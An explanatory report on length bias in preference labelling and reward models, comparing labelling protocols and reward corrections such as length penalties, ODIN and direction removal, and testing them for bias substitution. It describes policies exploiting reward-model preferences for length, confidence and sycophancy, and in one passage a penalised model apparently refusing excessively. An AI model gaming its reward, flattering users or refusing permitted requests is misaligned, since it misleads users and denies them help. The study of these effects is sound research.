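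Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) improved the method in *HelpSteer2*. At least three raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on all five qualities. For correctness, a 4 meant that everything was accurate and nothing necessary was missing. Raters could also tick boxes for false, irrelevant or missing information, and mark themselves as unsure if they couldn't verify a key fact. For verbosity, a 0 meant as concise as possible and a 4 meant particularly long for what the user had asked. In one example, a user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" and a full sentence saying the same thing both score 4 for correctness, but "No" scores 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while the full sentence scores 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness.

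A reward model trained on these scores predicts each quality separately, so the developer can choose how much weight to give each one. Wang and colleagues looked for the weights that best identified the better answer on a public benchmark. For one of their two models, correctness had a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, so two extra points of verbosity cancelled one point of correctness. When they trained policies with this model, they left verbosity out of the reward. The policy's answers averaged 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning and 1,497 after. It is a good sign that the answers didn't get longer, but training was short, and there was no similar run on ordinary preference labels to show how much the separate scores contributed.

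The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the original dataset to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced their raters less. That may be right, but the questions and the models that wrote the answers also changed. If the longer answers in HelpSteer2 were slightly worse on average, unbiased raters should have produced a negative correlation, so a value near zero could still reflect a bias toward longer answers.

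An answer can score 4 on the verbosity scale for repetition or for rich, insightful detail, so a negative weight on that score penalises both. Raters could score needless wording and useful detail separately, but they would then also have to judge what the reader needs.

Good scores take a lot of work to collect. Agreement on correctness started at a weighted kappa of 0.47 and reached 0.72 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters. Agreement on verbosity reached only 0.54. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

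### Whether an overall impression colours every score

Scores for different qualities may not be independent. Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect among crowdworkers, so if length creates a good first impression, it could also bias the correctness score. They found this effect even though different groups gave the overall scores and checked for errors. Dividing the work this way does not remove the problem, because the people who check for errors still see the whole answer.

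The HelpSteer2 scores are consistent with a halo effect. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Some of this is natural, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful, but the raters' limited agreement makes the figure suspiciously high. If we treat the final kappa of about 0.79 as the reliability of one rater's scores, the average of three has a reliability of:

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

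If raters' mistakes on one score were unrelated to their mistakes on the other, the correlation between the two averages could not be much above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The actual correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that raters who scored an answer too generously on one scale tended to do so on the other. A halo effect would cause this, but so would overlooking a false claim, because the rater would then score the answer too high on both scales.

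Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, but this is weak evidence that raters can score each attribute independently. Neither end of the verbosity scale is clearly good, so liking an answer wouldn't push its verbosity score in any particular direction.

Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters as partial remedies. Hiding the answers from the people who check their claims should help more, though this too is an inference. Someone who sees only "Vinegar voids the warranty on certain kettles", in plain text among claims from other answers, can't be swayed by the layout of the answer it came from. Some claims, however, can't be understood out of context. The developer can measure the remaining halo effect by comparing ordinary correctness scores with these isolated checks. If long answers score higher than the checks justify,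 length is still influencing the scores.

### Rubrics, marked passages and written reasons

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, written before anyone sees the answers. For the kettle question, it might require an acid such as vinegar, enough time for it to work, and a thorough rinse. It should also deduct points for dangerous advice, such as mixing vinegar with bleach. Once an answer meets the criteria, further paragraphs earn no more points. In principle this should reduce bias, but the argument isn't based on measurements. A bad rubric that lists every fact that might be relevant can still reward length, because longer answers will meet more of the criteria. Writing a good rubric requires someone who knows the subject to spend time on each question.

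Raters can also mark the passages they dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking increased the average time per pair from 419 to 455 seconds (9%). Raters marked about 4.7 disliked passages per answer, and the researchers could turn each into an additional training pair. The small increase in time suggests that careful raters were already looking for such faults. A count of marks would be a poor measure of quality, though, because a long answer has more passages to dislike.

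Requiring raters to write reasons for their choices can make them find a difference that matters, though Bharadwaj and colleagues could not isolate the effect of this requirement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters wrote about 100 words per choice. A language model classified 61% of these reasons as discussing correctness or completeness, 24% as discussing verbosity, and only 6% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or authority. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidelines had focused raters on substance.

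However, people don't always know what influenced them, as the experiment with rhyming aphorisms showed. Asking raters for reasons is therefore more useful for making them look closely than for proving that they were unbiased. "Response A is more detailed" should not count as a reason unless the rater names the detail and explains why it helps. HelpSteer3-Preference asked for only one or two sentences, which is enough to do this.

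### Ties

A rater who must choose between two equally good answers has little to judge by except surface features. Wang and colleagues nevertheless allowed no ties in HelpSteer2-Preference, because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences. Raters could reject both answers if neither was acceptable. Some still wrote that the answers were equal. In 22% of the tasks, the votes averaged out to no preference, and the researchers left those pairs out of training.

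The researchers also found that in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them. They see this as evidence that comparisons detect finer differences than scores do. Some of those preferences may reflect content, but raters who all like length or formatting would also be consistent.

A ties option can let raters avoid difficult decisions. Splitting it into "equally good" and "can't tell" would help, because the first is a judgment about the answers, while the second means that the pair needs more checking or a different rater. If "can't tell" becomes much more common late in a shift, fatigue is a likely cause.

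The evidence for more elaborate formats is weak so far. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tested one based on fuzzy sets, which can represent support, opposition and hesitation separately. It reports that agreement was 17.9% higher than with a forced choice and that each label took 15.7% less time. But only five raters used each format, and neither agreement nor labelling time shows whether raters relied on length.

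### Search tools and AI assistance

Web search is the simplest help to offer raters, and the guidelines for both Nvidia preference datasets encouraged it. HelpSteer3-Preference prohibited language-model tools. Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that caution about these tools is reasonable but that the ban is broader than necessary.

In one study, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output for the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw search results and quotations. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

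Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations were 84–86% accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. Showing only quotations and search results improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

In a later round, after more practice, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy. The raters also completed about half as many sentences an hour as in the first round, so part of their improvement may have come from spending longer on each one. A developer who introduces an assistant therefore has to keep testing whether it still helps.

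Model-written critiques can also sway raters by being long, fluent or confident. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, outperforms individual people but doesn't help human–AI teams do better than the AI alone. They also mention that more comprehensive critiques invent problems more often. Invented faults could hurt long answers most, since there is more text to criticise, while a critic biased towards formatting could have the opposite effect. Before using a critic, a developer can test it on pairs of answers in which one is a padded version of the other and see which it criticises. Showing critiques only after raters have recorded a first judgment should also limit over-reliance, as earlier research on AI advice found.

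AI can save more effort if people check only the claims on which its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, which left people only 280 of 1,918 sentences to check. With quotations and search results as aids, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. These were judgments about single sentences, so they don't show how such help would change preferences between whole answers.

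### The options compared

The table separates direct tests from methods that developers have used without isolating their effect, and from inferences.

| Change to the task | Support | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair answers of similar length | Reasoning about training | More answers to generate | Both answers omit something necessary |
| Rewrite both answers in one style | Reasoning from rewriting experiments | Checking that claims survive | Claims change or disappear |
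| Recruit experts | Direct comparison: slightly less preference for verbosity | Higher pay | Experts finish too fast to have read the answers |
| Give general warnings | Inference from psychology, mostly unfavourable | Very little | Raters reject useful detail |
| Add a concision rule | Used in practice, effect not isolated | Writing good examples | Worked examples reward extra facts |
| Judge truth before choosing | Inference from psychology | Minutes per claim | Planted false claims get through |
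| Show separate claims | Direct test on pairs of similar length | 18 seconds per pair | The longer list wins |
| Score correctness and verbosity separately | Used in practice, effect not isolated | Several raters per answer | Long answers score higher than claim checks justify |
| Use rubrics | Reasoning about the task | Expert time per question | Longer answers tick more irrelevant boxes |
| Mark disliked passages | Direct test of time only | 36 seconds per pair | The number of marks simply follows length |
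| Require reasons | Used in practice, effect not isolated | Writing time | "More detailed", with no detail named |
| Allow ties | Reasoning about forced choices | Fewer usable labels | Ties increase as raters tire |
| Provide search results and quotations | Direct test on single sentences | Building and retesting the tool | The benefit disappears with practice |
| Provide AI verdicts or critiques | Direct test of verdicts: over-reliance | Building and retesting the tool | Raters repeat the AI's mistakes |

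### An example protocol for factual questions

The protocol below combines several of these changes. Nobody has tested this exact combination, and its numerical limits are practical starting points.

1. Generate at least four answers to each question and pair two that differ in length by no more than 10%. For one question in five, choose a pair with a larger difference so that the labels also cover useful length.
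2. Before anyone reads the answers, have someone who knows the subject write a short rubric with necessary points and serious errors.
3. Use a language model to split both answers into plainly worded claims. Remove claims that both answers make and shuffle the rest with claims from other questions. Have a person compare a sample of the claims with the original answers.
4. Ask checkers who haven't seen the answers to mark each claim true, false or unresolved. Give them web search and quotations, without an AI verdict. If the same claim appears in another answer, reuse the result.
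5. Show the full answers to three other raters, with the rubric and with false and unresolved claims marked. Pay them by the hour. Let them choose A, B, "equally good" or "can't tell", and ask for one sentence naming the difference in content that decided the choice.
6. Keep each vote separately for training, and send "can't tell" pairs for further checking.

The developer then uses hidden padded pairs to test whether length still affects step 5. For each test question, a language model pads an answer and then shortens the padded version, following the double-rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. Someone checks that the two rewrites make the same claims. One rater compares the short rewrite with another model's answer, and a different rater compares the padded rewrite with that same answer. Neither rater sees both rewrites, so the padding is no easier to spot than in ordinary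 work. If length has no effect, the two rewrites should beat the other model's answer equally often, counting "equally good" as half a win.

About 1,100 test questions, or 2,200 comparisons, give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six percentage points. Showing raters both rewrites side by side would require only a quarter as many comparisons, but it would draw attention to the padding. The developer should also hide 200 pairs in which the longer version adds a necessary step, such as unplugging the kettle, and hide 200 false claims among the claims sent to checkers.

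The developer should stop and revise the task if any of these happens:

- The padded rewrites' win rate is more than 4.2 points above the short rewrites'. Chance alone would cause this at most about one time in forty.
- Raters choose the version with the necessary step less than 80% of the time, which suggests that they now penalise length too heavily.
- Checkers miss more than 20% of the planted false claims.

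The developer need not stop if padded rewrites win less often, because padding wastes the reader's time. If checkers miss planted errors, they probably need more time or better sources. If they catch the errors but raters still favour padding, the developer can show raters plain rewrites or decide more comparisons from the rubric. Either way, the revised task needs a new audit with fresh pairs.

Some labels from a failed batch may still be usable. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training label affects a reward model's performance on a chosen set of examples. If those examples favour concise answers, the labels that most reduce performance are good candidates for review. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested this on Anthropic's preference data. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random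 labels. In the suspicious pairs, the chosen answer often contained false information, while the rejected one was more accurate.

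## Correcting the reward model and checking the correction

A better labelling task only helps with new labels, and many developers start from a public dataset or somebody else's reward model. Even careful raters may leave some length bias in their labels. Developers can still correct the reward that those labels produce. The methods below all reduce a reward model's reliance on length in at least some tests. It is harder to show that they improve the policy, because a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may learn another way to raise it.

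### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest repair is a fixed penalty for each token:

corrected score = r(y) − α × length(y)

In the earlier example, each extra token raised the score by 0.0024, and training made the average answer 120 tokens longer. An α of 0.0024 would cancel that growth, and an α of 0.0012 would halve it. An α above 0.0024 would make answers shorter than they were before training.

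Choosing α is hard. Like the leaderboard corrections, a penalty removes credit for useful length. The relation between length and score can also shift as the policy changes. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports many training runs with and without such penalties. At a given average length, GPT-4 generally rated answers higher when training had included a penalty.

Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating the effect of length from the scores themselves. They fit a smooth curve m, which gives the typical score at each length, and subtract it:

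corrected score = r(y) − m(length(y))

Lamparth and colleagues report that the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, by an average of 2.93 points across 33 models. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected scores also had length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher.

This correction can go wrong because the curve mixes answers to different questions. Suppose answers about tax average 400 words and score 5, while answers about kettles average 100 words and score 3. A curve through both groups rises by 2 points over 300 words, even if length doesn't affect how the reward model scores answers about kettles. Subtracting the curve would then lower a kettle answer's score by about 0.67 points for every extra 100 words, creating a bias against longer answers.

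Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested the method on five reward models. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score (best-of-64 selection). On the AlpacaEval instructions, the correction reduced the earlier pooled correlation of 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares answers to the same question, and the average correlation among those rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics it rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and the share of correct solutions among those one reward model selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used one setting for every reward model, so tuning might have helped. Even so, someone checking only the pooled correlation would have concluded that the correction had almost completely worked, although the same-question correlation, which affects selection,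 had not improved.

### A separate output for length

ODIN, the method that gives the paper its name, builds the correction into the training of the reward model. The reward model gets two outputs, or heads: a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Training fits the sum of the two to the preference labels with the usual loss, and adds a second loss:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

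Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Lowering this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's correlation towards 1. A further term penalizes overlap between the internal features the two heads use. The developer then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

On held-out labels, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01 for ODIN's quality score, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The change looks smaller when the pairs are split by which answer the raters chose.

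| Raters chose | Ordinary reward model's accuracy | ODIN quality score's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

When raters had chosen the shorter answer, the quality score still matched their choice less than half the time. Raters chose the longer answer in about two-thirds of the pairs. Together, these figures imply that the longer answer scored higher in about 78% of pairs under the ordinary reward model and about 73% under ODIN's quality score. The near-zero correlation therefore overstates the improvement, probably because it also pools answers to different questions.

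Even so, eight college students who compared answers from policies with similar average lengths preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with a length penalty. Later attempts to reproduce the benefit were less successful. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Bu and colleagues built their own version of ODIN, its answers won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though they were also shorter. Kim and colleagues obtained a lower length-controlled win rate with ODIN than without it, but their ODIN policy was also worse than the model it was trained from, so the training run may simply have failed.

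Bu and colleagues also tried keeping the length score and learning how much weight to give it for each question. The policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%, again with shorter answers. The result comes from a single run, but varying the weight makes sense because some questions need longer answers than others.

### A length term in direct preference optimisation

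DPO has no separate score to correct, so Park and colleagues put the penalty in the loss for each labelled pair:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(c)/π_ref(c)] − β log[π(d)/π_ref(d)] + α × (length(c) − length(d)))

Here c is the chosen answer, d is the rejected one, and π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and its starting point. When the chosen answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the rater's preference, so training changes the policy less than it would without the term; when the chosen answer is shorter, training changes it more. In theory, the policy that minimizes this loss is the one reinforcement learning would reach with a penalty of α per token.

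The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those raters had chosen in the original data. Among policies with similar average lengths, those trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries of Reddit posts. But the penalised policies in these comparisons also had a smaller β, which let them drift further from the starting policy.

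With β at 0.05 both with and without the penalty, adding it lowered the win rate for summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues describe the decrease on this dataset as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant, and their estimate looks right, because with 256 answers per policy the gap is about two and a half standard errors. GPT-4's preference for longer text may explain some of the decrease.

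### Adding pairs in which the padded answer loses

A developer can also correct the reward model with extra training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for existing training pairs in which neither answer showed a particular surface feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Each new pair contributes the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected, with the feature added))

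They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples. Average disagreement with human majorities on their controlled pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The effect varied greatly between features, and the table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the altered version | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
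|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Almost all of the average improvement came from vagueness and jargon. In the length pairs, the reward models had chosen the longer version 60.1% of the time and now chose it about 45% of the time, closer to the human rate of 33.7%. Yet their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points. A reward model can choose the shorter version about as often as people do, but in different pairs.

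Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so training against these features moved their choices further from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard this as overcorrection. But each feature had only 100 pairs, so the changes in disagreement for length, lists and flattery could all be due to chance. The intervals also treat the results before and after training as separate samples, even though both come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis might give a clearer answer.

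Training on length, jargon and vagueness together had similar effects and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. The study didn't train policies on the corrected reward models. Kim and colleagues did, with similar pairs, and Lamparth and colleagues report that the policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% while its answers got shorter. That result comes from one small model.

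If the padded answer loses in every added pair, the reward model can fit those pairs by penalizing length in general. Some of the added pairs should therefore have a longer answer that wins because it contains a necessary step, such as unplugging the kettle.

Rebalancing the existing labels so that length no longer predicts the winner is cheaper, but it can leave the reward model little to learn from. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on their web questions, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

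### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer turns that list into a score. The researchers averaged h over wordy solutions to mathematics problems, did the same for concise solutions to the same problems, and took the difference. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is a direction, p, that roughly represents wordiness. They then removed it:

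h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far an answer lies along the direction, and setting α to 1 removes that component completely. If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the correction subtracts α(w · p)(p · h) from the score, so it works like a length penalty based on the reward model's internal representation of wordiness instead of a word count.

The correction narrowed the gap in accuracy between wordy and concise correct solutions, both for the older reward model that favoured length and for newer ones that penalised it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had decided to accept any loss under five points. That threshold is generous, because about five points separated the top five reward models on the leaderboard.

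The method also did better than Huang and colleagues' curve under best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval instructions, the average absolute correlation between score and length within each question fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models. The answers selected by the fifth model after the correction won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those it had selected before.

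On school mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the oldest reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the others changed by at most 0.2 points. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers estimated a new direction from everyday answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Developers may likewise need a new direction for each kind of question.

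Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward model rewarded higher confidence when it could identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing only half avoided the loss.

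The method failed for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too readily. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had favoured the right answer when the user suggested nothing. Removing an agreement direction reduced this only with side effects, such as less support for users who were right. Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models' scores varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. They expect this bias to be hard to remove because style is entangled with content.

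### When one bias replaces another

Most of these repairs target a single feature, but surface features tend to occur together. Longer answers may contain more lists, hedges and explanation, so changing the reward for length can change all of these too. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias redirects the policy's training towards another feature.

To define it, they compare two policies with the same starting point and β, one trained on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They then ask how the correction changes the average true quality of the answers, and whether it changes the average level of any other spurious feature.

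| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a contaminated success, the benefit of the correction outweighs any harm from the change in the other feature, so an overall quality score shows only improvement. The outcome can also depend on the data used to make the correction. For the same reward model, a length curve fitted to human labels could lead to a different cell of the table than one fitted to an LLM judge's labels.

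The definition of contaminated success is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another feature, including a decrease. If a length penalty made a policy better and less flattering, the result would still count. A change in another feature is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting that feature.

Replacing the preference labels can have a similar effect. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) considered ordinary preference labels biased towards wordy explanations, so they scored explanations by whether the text logically implied the correct answer. They found that optimising for this score alone led to short, repetitive snippets, so they combined it with a second model's rating of the explanation's quality.

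### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from overcorrection or substitution, even with perfect measurements of the answers' true quality.

A slightly adapted version of their proof shows why. Suppose length, confidence and true quality are uncorrelated in the test set, and each is measured in standard deviations. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. The correction looks ideal on the test set, because the score no longer depends on length and its correlation with true quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

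However, the three features may be correlated in the starting policy's answers. If they are normally distributed and β is 1, removing length from the reward lowers the average of each other feature by its correlation with length, or raises it if the correlation is negative. The table gives four possible starting policies.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
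|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the harmful substitution case, the starting policy's longer answers hedge more and are slightly better, so rewarding length had lowered confidence. Removing that reward raises confidence and reduces quality. The test set, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four cases, so every test score is identical too. In the original proof, confidence falls rather than rises in the two middle cases, which the definition also counts as a change.

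The proof establishes what can happen but not how often, and scores on fixed test sets are still informative about policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. These correlations are useful for choosing candidates but too weak to certify a particular correction.

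There is an exception when the test answers come from the starting policy itself. A developer who knows β can then weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will write. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces, such as the 320-token answers in the earlier example.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution during actual training. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and the reward model was one of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues had also tested. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps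 each.

They then tested the policies on questions unrelated to the training prompts. On TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was right. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. To measure sycophancy, they had a simulated user challenge each policy's answers and counted how often the policy replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

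| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The heavier penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its confidence also became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% with it. Training without a penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

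Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution. They argue that because hedging takes extra words, a length penalty discourages the policy from hedging, adding to the effect of reward models' known preference for confident answers.

### What one small model can establish

The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that the usual checks miss, but weaker evidence that it does so by making the policy more confident. The policy's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the heavier penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence.

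The researchers didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the confident answers this policy wrote, so the penalty could have damaged the policy's factual answers in some other way, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. They also didn't check whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, although they think this is unlikely.

There was little length growth to correct. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, and without a penalty the average rose only from 192 tokens to 204. With the lighter penalty, the average was 188 tokens and TriviaQA accuracy was 52% (95% interval 47% to 57%), which is compatible with no harm. Clear harm appeared only with the heavier penalty, which made answers considerably shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues think more runs would have revealed harm from the lighter penalty too, but the data are inconclusive.

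Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of length penalty on three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Late in training, GPT-4 began to rate the answers worse, and the remaining problem seemed to be excessive refusals. But Miao and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common. If it had, this side effect would have been nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so a developer can't assume that a length penalty will always have the same side effect.

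Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Researchers have therefore rarely tested for substitution properly, and we don't know how often they would find it if they did.

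Sycophancy is also worth checking, even though it didn't clearly change in the experiment. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because telling people they are wrong takes more explanation. A length penalty could therefore favour responses that endorse the behaviour.

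### A procedure for checking a correction

The procedure below follows the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, with some practical additions.

1. **Use at least two starting policies from different model families.** The same correction can help one policy and harm another.
2. **Optimise against both rewards.** From each starting policy, train one set of policies on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, with the same prompts, β and number of steps. Best-of-n selection is a cheaper but rougher substitute. Repeat each training run several times. TriviaQA accuracy under the heavier penalty had a 95% interval of 29% to 52%, far wider than sampling 1,000 questions would cause, so extra runs are more informative than extra questions.
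3. **Compare the spread of the scores.** Record their standard deviation on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction, because the scale of the scores affects how far training moves the policy. Rescaling the corrected scores makes the comparison fairer.
4. **Measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness on new questions.** Ask for short free-form answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and mark them against known answers. The reward model shouldn't do the marking, and neither should a judge that shares its biases. Ask for a stated probability with each answer, and challenge some correct answers to see whether the policy abandons them. Refusals and formatting are also worth tracking, because the results can't rule out substitution towards a feature that nobody measured.
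5. **Check that useful length survives.** Include questions whose answers need several steps, and count how many of the necessary steps each policy gives.

What to do next depends on the results:

- If correctness holds up and answers lose padding but not necessary steps, with no rise in confidence or sycophancy, the developer can use the correction.
- If confidence or sycophancy rises, the developer should test the corrected reward model on controlled pairs that differ in that feature. If it favours the feature, the developer can correct for both features together and repeat the whole check.
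- If correctness falls, the developer should try a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If a weaker version beats the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably standing in for useful content, and the reward model needs better labels.
- If the correction works from one starting policy but not from another, the developer should use it only where it worked and repeat the check whenever the starting policy changes.
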